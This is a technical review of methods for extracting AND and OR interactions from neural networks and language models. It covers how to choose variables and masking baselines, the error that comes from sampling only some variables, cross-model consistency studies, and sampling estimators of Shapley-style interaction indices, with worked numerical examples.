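These overlaps are very low. Ten variables form 1,024 sets, so two random selections of 100 sets would overlap by about 10% on average. Some of the disagreement probably involves weak effects near the bottom of the lists, but even the five strongest interactions differed in one example sentence.

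Chen and colleagues attribute this to separate local minima. But the problem is convex, because the objective is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of γ and ε and the limits on ε are simple bounds, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either several solutions tie for the smallest sum, or the optimiser stopped before it reached a minimum. Some ties certainly exist, since an AND effect and an OR effect on a single word are the same thing. An early stop is also plausible, because Chen and colleagues drew the starting values from a normal distribution with variance 1, which initially gives a tenth-order interaction a random error of typical size 32.

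Li and Zhang usually start with all values at zero. This makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't show that the result is the only good one. AND-only interactions avoid the problem because the scores determine them uniquely.

Chen and colleagues address this by jointly explaining two networks trained for the same task. For each set of variables, the objective mainly penalises the larger of the two networks' absolute effects, so giving the second network the same interaction adds little to the penalty. In one example, this raised the number of shared interactions among the 50 strongest from 16 to 25. Li and colleagues used a similar joint fit to compare networks before and after pruning. A joint fit gives more stable comparisons, but it also favours agreement, so some of the overlap it finds is due to the fit itself.

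### Reported costs and how they grow

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, a single GPU ran the 1,024 masked prompts in two batches of 512. The optimisation then took another 30 to 60 seconds per prompt on the CPU. The arithmetic takes longer here than for a single transform because the optimiser recomputes all the interactions at every step.

The table extends these figures to more variables. CPU times beyond ten variables are projections, which assume the optimiser uses the fast transform and needs the same number of steps.

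| Variables | Model calls | Batches of 512 | AND and OR effects | CPU time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 30 to 60 seconds |
| 12 | 4,096 | 8 | 8,192 | 2 to 5 minutes |
| 15 | 32,768 | 64 | 65,536 | 24 to 48 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 | 2,097,152 | 17 to 34 hours |

The calculation grows much faster without the fast transform. Li and Zhang write it as multiplication by a 2^n × 2^n matrix, which quadruples in size with each added variable. At 20 variables the matrix has about 1.1 trillion entries. If the 30 seconds at ten variables came from multiplying by the full matrix, 20 variables would take about a year. Someone who needs only AND interactions can skip the optimisation and apply one fast transform, and the model calls then take the most time.

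Chen and colleagues report similar times for joint extraction from two networks: 45 seconds per sentence for sentiment, 47 seconds for next-word prediction and 27 seconds for images of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues report six to eight hours for language-model experiments on 100 sentences.

Few of these studies go far beyond ten variables. Wang and colleagues used 13 words, which have 8,192 masks. In some sentences of 15 tokens, Chen and colleagues treated every token as a variable and confirmed that the interactions still matched the network's outputs. In one image test, Zhang and colleagues started with 25 blocks, which have 33.6 million masks. They considered this intractable, so they merged neighbouring blocks until they had 13.

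### Ways of choosing the variables

The usual methods depend on the type of data:

| Study | Input | Chosen variables | Masked state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* | Sentences | Ten random words, after removal of function words | Baseline embedding |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts | Ten words or phrases, picked by hand | Baseline embedding |
| Wang and colleagues | Instructions | 13 words, excluding punctuation and common function words | Mask token |
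| Zhang and colleagues | Photographs | The ten most active of 25 blocks | Baseline vector in an early layer |
| Li and colleagues | Photographs | The ten highest-scoring of 49 or 64 patches | Baseline vector in an early layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Eight patches from the digit itself | Zeros |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3D motorbikes | Nine annotated parts, such as the seat and front wheel | Points moved to the object's centre |

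For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divide the output of an early layer into a 5×5 grid and use the ten blocks with the highest average activation as variables. The other 15 blocks stay unmasked. Each position in the layer depends on nearby pixels, so the blocks around a masked one may still contain some of its information.

Li and colleagues rank image patches with Integrated Gradients, an older method for scoring individual variables. The method adds up how sensitive the output is to each variable as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value.

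Chen and colleagues label the relevant part of each digit by hand, because most of the image is black background. For next-word prediction they use the first 30 words of a document, or slightly more if the following word has little meaning of its own. They then draw ten meaningful words at random.

### Phrases and sentences as variables

Larger units reduce the number of masks without leaving any text out. A 60-word paragraph with five sentences has about 10^18 masks if each word is a variable, 32,768 if the text is divided into 15 phrases, and 32 if each sentence is a variable. Grouping tokens into words also reduces the number of masks, and it makes models easier to compare. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-2 splits "Elements" into two tokens while LLaMA-7B treats it as one.

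The drawback is that the method can no longer detect interactions within a unit. In the double-negative example from the first section, "never" and "fails" had effects of −1 each and an interaction of +4. If the analyst treats "never fails" as one variable, it has a single effect of +2, which is correct for the phrase as a whole but hides the double negative. In general, an AND interaction between phrases is the sum of all the word-level interactions that include at least one word from each of those phrases and no words from any other phrase.

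The best unit therefore depends on the question. Sentences work for finding which parts of a long document support an answer, but studying negation requires individual words.

### Complete inside the chosen set, silent outside it

Enumeration over ten variables finds every interaction among them, including high-order ones that random sampling could miss. It cannot find an interaction between two words in the fixed context. If an effect involves both chosen and fixed words, the method assigns it to the chosen ones alone, which can make its order look lower than it is.

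Wang and colleagues use a prompt that contains a question about the old name of the Go Between Bridge in Brisbane and a passage that gives the answer. All ten variables come from the question, and the passage stays unmasked throughout. The interactions can therefore show how the words of the question work together when the passage is present, but not which part of the passage the model used.

A close match between the interactions and the scores does not rule out such gaps, because the AND and OR effects together reproduce the scores on all 1,024 masks to within the noise limit for any choice of ten words, even irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that the explanation is faithful only to the network's use of the selected variables.

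One extra model call gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose that masking the ten chosen words lowers the log-odds from 6 to 5, while masking every word in the prompt lowers them to −4. The chosen words then account for 1 point of the 10-point drop, and the rest depends on words that the analysis never varied. This comparison can mislead, because large positive and negative effects of the chosen words may cancel.

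### How the choice can favour the analyst's expectations

Every selection rule relies on a guess about what the network uses. Chen and colleagues skip function words and pronouns in film reviews because they expect these words to have few interactions. But their own example of an interaction, "raining cats and dogs", includes "and". Li and Zhang's example, "take it easy", includes the pronoun "it". A filter for function words would exclude both words from the variables.

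Negation is a more serious case. Wang and colleagues exclude from the variables the words on a standard list from the software library NLTK, which includes "no" and "not". If a review calls a film "not good" and "not" stays fixed, masking "good" removes a criticism. The explanation would then give "good" a negative effect of its own and omit the negation. The rule may also vary in practice, since "is", "the" and "of" are among the variables in their printed example prompts.

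Choosing phrases by hand also assumes that the network treats each phrase as a unit. An analyst who treats "cats and dogs" as one variable cannot discover whether the network handles the words separately. Hand-annotated object parts raise the same problem, since a network might recognise a motorbike from a contour that crosses several parts.

Automatic rankings avoid personal judgement but have their own biases. High activation in an early layer may reflect strong edges or contrast rather than importance for the prediction. Integrated Gradients ranks patches by their net contribution, so a patch that raises the model's score in some combinations and lowers it in others can receive an attribution near zero, even though such patches are of particular interest when studying interactions.

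A random draw from all the words would avoid these preferences, but many draws would contain mostly function words. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* filters the words first and then draws at random, which is a reasonable compromise. The analyst cannot pick the words that support a favoured conclusion, and the filter, which readers can inspect, is the only systematic exclusion.

### Are masked inputs too unnatural?

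Even when the variables are well chosen, masked inputs, such as sentences with ten words blanked out, differ from the ordinary text and images that networks learn from. The output on a masked input may partly reflect the blanks, in which case the interactions depend on the baseline value as well as on the words.

The formula for AND interactions makes this a real concern. The effect of a single word is v({i}) − v(∅), the difference between the network's outputs with nine and ten words masked, so the simplest effects come from the least natural inputs. If the network reacts oddly only when all ten words are masked, that one output changes the interactions of all 1,023 non-empty sets in an AND-only description. Adding OR interactions can prevent this, because a single OR effect on all ten words, together with a change in the constant, reproduces the odd output exactly. A strong OR effect on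 all the variables may therefore indicate a problem with the baseline.

Wang and colleagues review the weaknesses of common image baselines. Zeros or average values can add artificial grey or black spots, while blurring removes fine detail but keeps coarse shapes. Zhang and colleagues move the points of a motorbike part to the object's centre, which has a similar drawback because it creates a dense cluster that no real motorbike has.

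For text, Wang and colleagues use a mask token as the baseline. They argue that it removes a word's meaning without creating an unnatural input, but they don't compare it with other baselines. The argument is most plausible for BERT, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining. But only about one token in eight was a mask token in that training, a much smaller share than in a short sentence with ten masked words. The argument is weaker for the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models they also study. Those models learned to predict the next token from ordinary text without a mask token, so they have not learned to treat any substitute for it as a missing word.

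Another reply is to learn the baseline instead of choosing it by hand. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Jie Ren and others for optimising baseline values, but report no test of whether it makes the interactions more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues describe the same work as using interactions to define the best baseline. If so, the resulting interactions aren't independent evidence that the baseline is right.

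The fixed context offers some protection. In Chen and colleagues' next-word experiments, the prompts had at least 30 words, so masking never hid more than a third of the text. For most sentences in the tests described earlier, the average score never fell as more words were unmasked. This is indirect evidence that masking does not make networks behave erratically on average, but it does not rule out a bias that grows steadily with the number of blanks.

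A direct test would be to repeat the extraction with several baselines and keep the interactions that persist. With ten variables and three baselines, this takes 3,072 model calls and about two to three minutes of optimisation per prompt. The AND-OR division can change between runs, so the comparison should use AND-only interactions or the same starting values of γ each time. Otherwise, differences due to the optimiser could be mistaken for differences due to the baseline.

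## When a subset of variables gives a stable distribution

Ten words from a long prompt cannot give a complete list of its interactions, but many studies only need to know how a network's interactions are distributed over orders, or whether one network relies on complex interactions more than another. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* argues that a small set of meaningful words is often enough for these purposes. Zhang and colleagues argue the same in their study of fine-tuning, and suggest that fewer than ten pieces of text are often enough. If this is right, the number of model calls need not grow with the length of the prompt.

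Whether a subset of variables is enough depends on the aim. To list the interactions of one input, the analyst needs every relevant word, because leaving out a word leaves out all its interactions. A distribution over orders is less sensitive to omissions. It adds up the positive and the negative effects at each order, so a missing interaction matters little if the subset contains others like it. Comparing two networks can be easier still, because an error that affects both equally cancels out.

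Error can come from sampling the variables, the masks or the inputs. Studies that run all 1,024 masks of ten words have no error from sampling masks, but ten other words or twenty other prompts might give a different distribution.

### What happens to the words left out

Let C be the set of chosen words and B the set of all other words. The analyst can either mask the words in B throughout or keep them as fixed context.

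Masking B does not change the interactions among the chosen words, because I(S) depends only on inputs in which every word outside S is masked. The analysis omits only the interactions that involve words in B.

Keeping B does change them. The network's output is now v(T ∪ B), where T is the set of chosen words that the mask keeps. Every subset of T ∪ B consists of a part S from T and a part L from B, so the inverse formula becomes

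v(T ∪ B) = Σ over S ⊆ T of [Σ over L ⊆ B of I(S ∪ L)].

This is a sum of AND effects on subsets of T, and only one set of AND effects can reproduce all the outputs. The effect that the analyst measures for S is therefore

I_B(S) = Σ over L ⊆ B of I(S ∪ L).

It contains the effect of S itself plus every interaction between S and the fixed words. Interactions entirely within B go into the constant.

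Leaving "never" out of the chosen words in the double-negative example gives these results:

| Effect | Full analysis | "Never" masked | "Never" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| fails | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| impress | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| never, fails | +4 | not measured | not measured |

When "never" is present, the effect of "fails" changes from −1 to +3. This number is correct, since masking "fails" in "never fails" lowers the score by 3. But the analysis now describes the network as a sum of single-word effects, although the largest effect comes from a pair of words.

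An OR effect disappears if one of its words is in the fixed context, because the effect is then active on every mask and becomes part of the constant. For example, if "boring" and "disappointing" are substitutes and "disappointing" stays unmasked, masking "boring" changes nothing.

How much a fixed context lowers an interaction's apparent order depends on the length of the prompt. For an AND interaction on three words, the next table gives the probability that none, one, two or all three of them are among ten words the analyst chooses at random. The number chosen is the order at which the interaction appears.

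| Words in the prompt | In the constant | As order 1 | As order 2 | As order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 72.7% | 24.8% | 2.5% | 0.07% |

With 100 words, about 91% of the three-word interactions that appear look like single-word effects. Fixing the context can therefore be part of the reason a network is found to rely mainly on low-order interactions.

### How rarely a random subset contains an interaction

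Masking the other words avoids this mixing, but then the subset shows only interactions whose words all happen to be in it. For r words drawn at random from n, the probability of including a given set of k words is

π(k) = [r(r−1)…(r−k+1)] / [n(n−1)…(n−k+1)].

| Order k | 10 of 20 words | 10 of 100 words | Sets represented by each included set, at 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
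| 2 | 0.24 | 0.0091 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.00074 | about 1,350 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.000054 | about 18,700 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.0000033 | about 299,000 |

The uncorrected distribution therefore greatly overstates the share of low-order interactions. Suppose a 100-word input has 50 interactions each of orders one, two and three, all of size 1, so that each order has a third of the total effect. A random ten-word subset contains on average 5 of the single-word effects, 0.45 of the pairs and 0.04 of the triples. Averaged over many subsets, about 91% of the effect would appear to be first-order and less than 1% third-order.

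The standard correction divides each effect by its probability of inclusion. The effect of a triple in the subset is then multiplied by about 1,350, and that of a pair by 110. On average over all possible draws, this gives the correct total at every order up to ten, including the total of absolute effects.

An estimate that is correct on average can still vary too much between draws to be useful. Suppose the input has 200 triples of size 1, so the true third-order total is 200. A draw contains 0.15 of these triples on average. About six draws in seven contain none and give an estimate of zero, while a draw with a single triple gives about 1,350. If the triples entered the subset independently, about 670 draws would be needed to reduce the standard error to 10%. Triples that share words tend to enter together, which makes the error larger.

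At 1,024 masks per draw, 670 draws take about 690,000 model calls. Running every mask that keeps at most three of the 100 words takes 166,751 calls and gives every AND interaction up to order three exactly. Reweighting is more practical when the input is only a little longer than the subset. With 20 words, one draw would contain about 21 of the 200 triples, so the error would be roughly 20% before allowing for shared words.

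Reweighting also requires known selection probabilities. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* draws at random from the meaningful words of a prompt, so these probabilities are known for those words and zero for the function words it removes. Reweighting could therefore estimate totals only for the meaningful words. When words are picked by hand, the probabilities are unknown. If the other words stay in the prompt, reweighting cannot recover the original interaction orders, because each measured effect is already a sum over several of them.

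### Merging words into random groups

Merging the words of an input into a few groups makes it possible to compute high-order interactions without many masks. Wang and colleagues do this when training a small language model to imitate a larger one. They penalize complex interactions, which they define as those involving at least a third of the words. Calculating all of these at every training step would take far too much compute, so they randomly divide the words into groups and treat each group as one variable.

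Each group must contain at least a third of the words, so there can be at most three groups. With 13 words, the minimum group size is five, which allows only two groups. The method then needs four masks per example instead of 8,192.

But a group's effect, like a phrase's, is a sum of word-level interactions, including the effects of single words, so it is not a complex interaction as defined. The interaction between two groups of six and seven words covers 8,001 of the 8,191 non-empty sets, including 42 of the 78 pairs. A network with no interactions more complex than pairs could therefore receive a large penalty, and one with many complex interactions could avoid it if their effects cancelled.

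The penalty still works reasonably well as a training signal. Wang and colleagues report better answers in most of their settings, and a separate word-level analysis found sparser complex interactions. However, four masks are not enough to measure how effects are distributed over orders, because effects of every order enter the same few sums.

### Averaging pairs over many contexts

Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, use a different kind of sampling that doesn't restrict the analysis to a small set of variables. They take a pair of variables i and j, keep a random set S of m others, and calculate

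Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The average over all contexts of size m is the pair's multi-order interaction of order m. We can estimate it from a sample of contexts, using four model calls per context regardless of how many variables the input has. Averaging its absolute value over pairs and inputs gives a profile of interaction strength across context sizes. In the image and tabular networks that Deng and colleagues studied, this profile was typically high for very small and very large contexts and low in between.

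"Order" has a different meaning here. It is the number of other variables present, not the number that act together. The fixed-context formula gives the relation between the two, because Δ(i, j, S) is the pair's measured effect when S is the context. A random context of size m includes a given set L with probability C(m,|L|)/C(n−2,|L|), so

multi-order interaction = Σ over L of [C(m,|L|)/C(n−2,|L|)] · I({i, j} ∪ L),

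where L ranges over all sets of the other n − 2 variables.

With 100 variables, an AND effect of size 1 on just i and j contributes 1 at every m. An effect of size 1 on i, j and one more variable contributes m/98, which rises from 0 when no other variables are present to 1 when all of them are. A high value at large m can therefore come from three-variable effects and does not imply that dozens of variables act together.

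Sampling every pair and context at random makes this method less dependent on the analyst's choice of words, but it cannot list the interactions of one input. It also overstates the strength of interactions at orders where they are weak, unless the sample of contexts is large, because random error in an estimated average raises its absolute value when the true average is near zero.

### What the cross-model study found

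*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* bases its argument on a study of whether different language models use the same interactions. The study covers 16 open-weight models, from BERT-large to models with about 14 billion weights, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA. It uses 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and compares only selected pairs of models to limit computation.

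An interaction is shared if it is salient in both models and its effect has the same sign in both. For each predicted token, the study found 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared interactions were stronger on average, had lower orders and were mostly positive, while the effects of the others largely cancelled each other out.

The study then measured how much of the score comes from shared interactions:

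κ = |sum of shared effects| / (|sum of shared effects| + |sum of non-shared effects|).

Among the more advanced models, κ was between 61% and 77% on the financial texts. Older or weaker models, such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B, had lower values. The pattern was similar on Wikipedia. The researchers conclude that advanced models may be converging on a common set of interactions.

This measure can overstate how much is shared because it sums the effects in each group before taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the shared effects add up to +3 and the non-shared effects are +10 and −9. Then κ is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, although the absolute values of the non-shared effects add up to 19. The 75% is therefore not the fraction of the model's interactions that another model shares.

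Chance also explains part of the overlap. Ten words have 2,046 non-empty AND and OR sets. If two models each had 80 salient interactions chosen at random from these, they would share about three, about 1.5 of them with matching signs. The lower end of the range, 2, is therefore close to chance, and the upper end, 22, is far above it.

The link with low order needs a similar control, because low-order interactions would be more likely to match even if the models had nothing in common. A ten-word input has only 10 single words but 252 sets of five words. If each model has ten salient AND effects of each size, all ten single-word effects must match across the two models, while chance would produce an average of only about 0.4 matches among the five-word effects.

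Some of the disagreement between models may also come from the extraction, since even two runs on the same BERT network gave very different lists. The overlap between different models would be easier to judge alongside the overlap between two extractions from the same model.

The choice of token depends on both models, which complicates comparisons between pairs. Two strong models will often assign high probability to the same token, but the token chosen for a strong and a weak model may not be very likely under either. Some of the difference in κ may therefore come from the token rather than the models' interactions.

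Twenty prompts is also a small sample for estimating the average κ. If κ varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, its average would have a 95% margin of about ±9 points. Variation that large is plausible, since the study reports that shared interactions dominate on some prompts and non-shared ones on others. A gap like the one between 61% and 77% could be real, but small differences between pairs could easily be due to chance.

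The study does not test whether ten words are enough, because it analyses one set of ten words per prompt and does not compare it with other words or set sizes. The remark that a small set is often sufficient appears in a discussion of how much computation is needed. The consistent results across two datasets support the general pattern, but the words were selected in the same way for both.

### What other studies from 2026 tested

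Zhang and colleagues make the claim most directly, writing that a small number of salient words usually gives a stable distribution of interactions. They refer to extensive experiments but give no figures comparing different word sets. They do show that the same two stages of fine-tuning appear in seven combinations of model and dataset. They also follow the same words through training, so the differences between words partly cancel out in each comparison. This is good evidence that their main trend is robust, but weaker evidence that the distribution at any one point in training would remain stable if the words were changed.

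Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the fixed context more directly in a much larger study, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which covered 50 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Their variables were the words of the question and the answer options. They left the surrounding template, with labels such as "Answer:", unmasked, and used five templates that differed only in formatting, such as capital letters or a double colon.

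These small changes had large effects on individual interactions. When the model's answer changed from one template to another, about 50% of the salient interactions reversed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half. Only 2.7% to 6.8% remained similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable.

A reversal rate of 50% is about what one would expect if the signs under the two templates were unrelated and positive and negative effects were equally common. For those inputs, a list of interactions describes the question combined with a particular template, so it is little guide to the question in general. This can happen because the template's words belong to B in the fixed-context formula, so every measured effect includes interactions with them.

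Qin and colleagues found that low-order interactions were the most stable and high-order ones the least. This is probably partly because the arithmetic of high-order interactions magnifies small changes in the outputs. Differences between runs of the AND-OR extraction may also contribute.

Comparisons between models held up much better than individual interactions. Qin and colleagues score each model by the relative change in its salient interactions. For an interaction with effects a and b under two templates, the change is

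|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|)/2].

This measure is 0 if the effects are equal and 2 if they have opposite signs. Its average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the researchers varied the threshold for a salient interaction across 16 values, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.99, and a model typically moved by fewer than two places. The ranking is therefore robust to the threshold, although the researchers used the same words for every threshold.

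They also repeated the study on longer, open-ended instructions, mainly with Llama-2 models. They dropped function words and merged related words into phrases, leaving 13 variables in their printed example. The main conclusions were the same: larger models, fine-tuned models and models given worked examples in the prompt were less sensitive to the template. But because the dataset, task and variables all changed together, we can't tell from this result how much the choice of variables alone matters.

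Wang and colleagues say 13 words are enough for their dataset because its instructions are usually short. They tested a different choice, the cut-off between simple and complex interactions, and got consistent results when they set it at a fifth, a third and half of the words. Some of the differences they report are small. For LLaMA-7B, the overlap with the larger model's strongest 10% of interactions was 21.4% before training. It rose to 31.6% with one training method but only to 21.6% with another. The 10.2-point gain is more likely than the 0.2-point gain to hold if different words are chosen.

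The checks in these studies fall short of a direct test in different ways:

| Study | Variables | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* | Ten random meaningful words | Models and datasets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Words sampled from the prompt | Models, datasets and amount of fine-tuning |
| Qin and colleagues | Question and option words, or selected words and phrases | Models, datasets, templates and salience threshold |
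| Wang and colleagues | 13 meaningful words | Models, training methods and cut-off for complex interactions |

A direct test would change the words while leaving the prompt and the network the same.

### When to expect stability

A subset is most likely to give a stable distribution if many interactions of similar size contribute to each order. The choice of words then matters less, because different subsets contain roughly the same mix of interactions. A single dominant interaction can make the distribution less stable. If one pair of words accounts for half of the total effect in a 20-word prompt, a random choice of ten words includes both members only 24% of the time, and the measured distribution depends mainly on whether both are included.

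The chosen words should also resemble the words they represent. Ten nouns can represent other nouns, but not the negations and conjunctions that a filter has removed. If the other words stay in place, their interactions with the chosen words should be weak. Otherwise the distribution may be repeatable but still show orders that are too low.

A subset can give a biased distribution for each of two networks and still be good enough to compare them, as long as the bias is about the same for both. Similar bias is plausible for two checkpoints of one model, but less plausible for a small model that uses single words and a large one that combines information from the whole prompt. In that case, the fixed context would hide more of the large model's high-order interactions.

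### A test with resampled words

When an input is short, an analyst can compute the full distribution and compare subsets of the variables with it. A 15-word sentence has 32,768 masks, which take about half a minute to run at 1,000 masked inputs per second. If these outputs are stored, the analyst can examine all 3,003 choices of ten words without running the network again, whether the other five words are masked or left in place. Comparing each result with the full distribution shows how much the choice of words matters and whether the results are wrong on average. AND-only interactions are safer here, as they are in a test of baselines.

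Longer prompts have too many words to analyse in full, but the analyst can still compare subsets of different sizes. A run with 12 chosen words takes 4,096 model calls, which cover every mask needed to analyse any six, eight or ten of those words with the rest kept in place. If the share of high-order effects keeps rising as the subset grows, ten words are too few. Because these smaller subsets overlap, the analyst also needs new subsets drawn from the whole prompt.

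Suppose the quantity of interest is the share of absolute effect at orders one to three. Let s_p be its standard deviation between prompts and s_w its standard deviation between word sets from the same prompt. With P prompts and R independent word sets per prompt, the standard error of the average is

√(s_p²/P + s_w²/(P·R)).

For illustration, take s_p = 0.10 and s_w = 0.15:

| Prompts | Word sets per prompt | Model calls | Standard error |
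|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20,480 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 5 | 102,400 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 1 | 102,400 | 0.018 |

For the same number of calls, 100 prompts with one word set each give a more precise average than 20 prompts with five each. But one set per prompt isn't enough to separate the two sources of variation. A sensible design therefore tests several word sets per prompt on a small pilot sample to estimate s_w, then uses most of the remaining calls for new prompts.

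To compare two models, the analyst should use the same prompts, words and target token for both, and calculate the difference for each word set. If each model's result varies by 0.15 between word sets and the results have a correlation of 0.8, their difference varies by only about 0.09. If the words were chosen independently for each model, it would vary by 0.21. The comparison is stable if the difference keeps its sign across most word sets and is large relative to its standard error. The sign should also stay the same as the sets grow from six to twelve words, because drawing new ten-word sets cannot reveal a bias shared by all sets of that size.

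## Sampling masks to estimate interactions up to a fixed order

Running the network on every mask is possible only for a small set of variables. The methods below instead keep all n variables, run the network on a random sample of masks, and estimate scores for sets of up to k variables, where k is usually two or three. An interaction index defines what these scores mean. The methods don't assume sparsity, but they have to score every set of up to k variables.

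### Interaction indices

The common indices are built from the discrete derivative, which is the effect of a set S in the presence of other variables T:

Δ(S, T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L).

This discrete derivative is the AND interaction of S measured with T as the only fixed context and everything else masked. If T is empty, it is the ordinary AND interaction I(S). An index is a weighted combination of the discrete derivatives over all possible contexts, and indices differ in their weights.

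The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight and divides it equally among the contexts of that size. For single variables, it is the Shapley value. For a pair, it equals the Shapley value of the two merged into one variable, minus each variable's Shapley value when the other is always masked. The index's scores do not generally add up to the total change in output, v(N) − v(∅). A later variant, the n-Shapley values, corrects the lower-order scores so that all the scores together add up to this total.

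Two other indices preserve the total by construction. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the exact AND interactions of sets smaller than k and spreads all larger effects over the sets of size k. Faith-Shap uses weighted least squares to choose the scores whose sums best predict the masked outputs. The Banzhaf index weights every context equally and doesn't preserve the total. In the notation of the first section, it equals (−2)^|S| · F(S), a rescaled Fourier coefficient.

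All five indices give +4 to the pair "never" and "fails" in the double-negative example, which has no effects involving more than two words. The indices differ when such effects exist. The table shows how each index, limited to k = 2, represents a single AND effect of size 1 on three words.

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
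| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |

A pairwise score therefore does not prove that there is a pairwise effect. A single AND effect on ten words gives each of their 45 pairs a Shapley interaction of 1/9, and a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether they come from that one effect or from 45 weaker pairwise effects.

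### Permutation sampling

The oldest estimator puts the variables in random order and computes the discrete derivative for each pair of adjacent variables, with all the preceding variables as context. The average of a pair's derivatives over many orders estimates its Shapley interaction.

The drawback is that each ordering of the words updates few scores. An ordering of 100 words contains 99 of the 4,950 pairs as neighbours, and each pair takes four model calls, for a total of 396, or about 200 if the program stores repeated outputs. For triples, 784 calls update 98 of the 161,700 scores. The Shapley-Taylor version updates every pair with each ordering, but needs 19,800 calls.

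Permutation sampling has the advantage of measuring interactions directly. If a network only adds up separate pieces of evidence, every pairwise derivative is zero and the estimates are exact from the first order. The next method needs far fewer model calls but lacks this property.

### SHAP-IQ: using every output for every score

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearranged the definition of an index into a single sum over masks. Any mask T splits in exactly one way into a part inside S and a context outside it, so each output appears once:

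index(S) = Σ over all masks T of γ(T, S) · v(T),

γ(T, S) = (−1)^(|S|−|T∩S|) · w(|T| − |T∩S|).

Here w is the weight that the index gives to a context of that size. Only γ depends on S, so one model call can update the scores of all sets. If masks are drawn with probability p(T), the average of γ(T, S) · v(T)/p(T) over the sample estimates the index.

An update in the double-negative example can be worked out by hand. With three words, a pair has two contexts, the third word present or absent, and each has a weight of 1/2. Suppose the sampler picks a mask size from 0 to 3 at random, then a random mask of that size, and draws the mask that keeps "never" and "fails". The output for this mask is 2, and the probability of drawing it is 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12.

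- For "never" and "fails", the mask keeps both words, so γ = +1/2 and the contribution is 2 · 1/2 · 12 = 12.
- For "never" and "impress", the mask keeps one of the two, so γ = −1/2 and the contribution is −12.
- For "fails" and "impress", the contribution is also −12.

The exact scores are 4, 0 and 0, so one mask gives a very poor estimate. The next table lists what each possible draw would contribute to the score of "never" and "fails".

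| Words kept | Output | Probability | γ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/4 | +1/2 | 0 |
| never | −1 | 1/12 | −1/2 | 6 |
| fails | −1 | 1/12 | −1/2 | 6 |
| impress | +1 | 1/12 | +1/2 | 6 |
| never, fails | +2 | 1/12 | +1/2 | 12 |
| never, impress | 0 | 1/12 | −1/2 | 0 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 1/12 | −1/2 | 0 |
| all three | +3 | 1/4 | +1/2 | 6 |

The contributions, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 4. Their standard deviation is about 3.7, so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.37.

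SHAP-IQ reduces this error in two ways. It subtracts v(∅) from every output. When the budget is large enough, it also evaluates every mask that keeps very few or nearly all variables, and samples masks only for the sizes in between. When Fumagalli and colleagues plotted n-Shapley values, adding the sampled part to the exactly computed part made the estimate less accurate.

SHAP-IQ's estimates of n-Shapley and Shapley-Taylor scores provably always add up to the correct total. Errors in individual scores cancel in the sum, so a correct total is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

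### SVARM-IQ: averaging similar masks

In SHAP-IQ, large positive and negative contributions cancel only on average. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, addressed this by sorting the masks into groups before combining them. For a pair i and j, they keep four averages for each number of other variables present: the average output with both i and j, with only i, with only j, and with neither. The Shapley interaction is then

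1/(n − 1) · Σ over sizes of [both − only i − only j + neither].

For every pair of inputs, each mask belongs to exactly one group. For example, a mask that keeps 40 of 100 words contains both members of 780 pairs, one member of 2,400 and neither member of 1,770. One model call therefore updates 4,950 averages.

Grouping helps most when outputs depend mainly on how many words are present. Suppose the output is 5 whenever at least one word is present. Once each group has one mask, all the group averages are exactly 5, apart from the fully masked input, and they cancel completely. SHAP-IQ would still have to average out large contributions of opposite sign.

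Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that the estimates are unbiased. For pairs, the mean squared error is at most twice the sum of the variances within the groups, divided by the number of sampled masks. The proof requires a warm-up in which every group receives its own mask, which would take about 1.9 million model calls with 100 words. The main algorithm has no warm-up and leaves empty groups at zero, so its estimates can be biased when the budget is small. With 100 words, it also has to keep about 2 million averages in memory for pairs and 127 million for triples.

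### KernelSHAP-IQ: fitting the scores by regression

Shapley values are also the solution of a regression problem. If v(∅) = 0, they are the numbers φ(i) that add up to v(N) and minimise

Σ over masks T of [v(T) − Σ over i in T of φ(i)]² / C(n − 2, |T| − 1),

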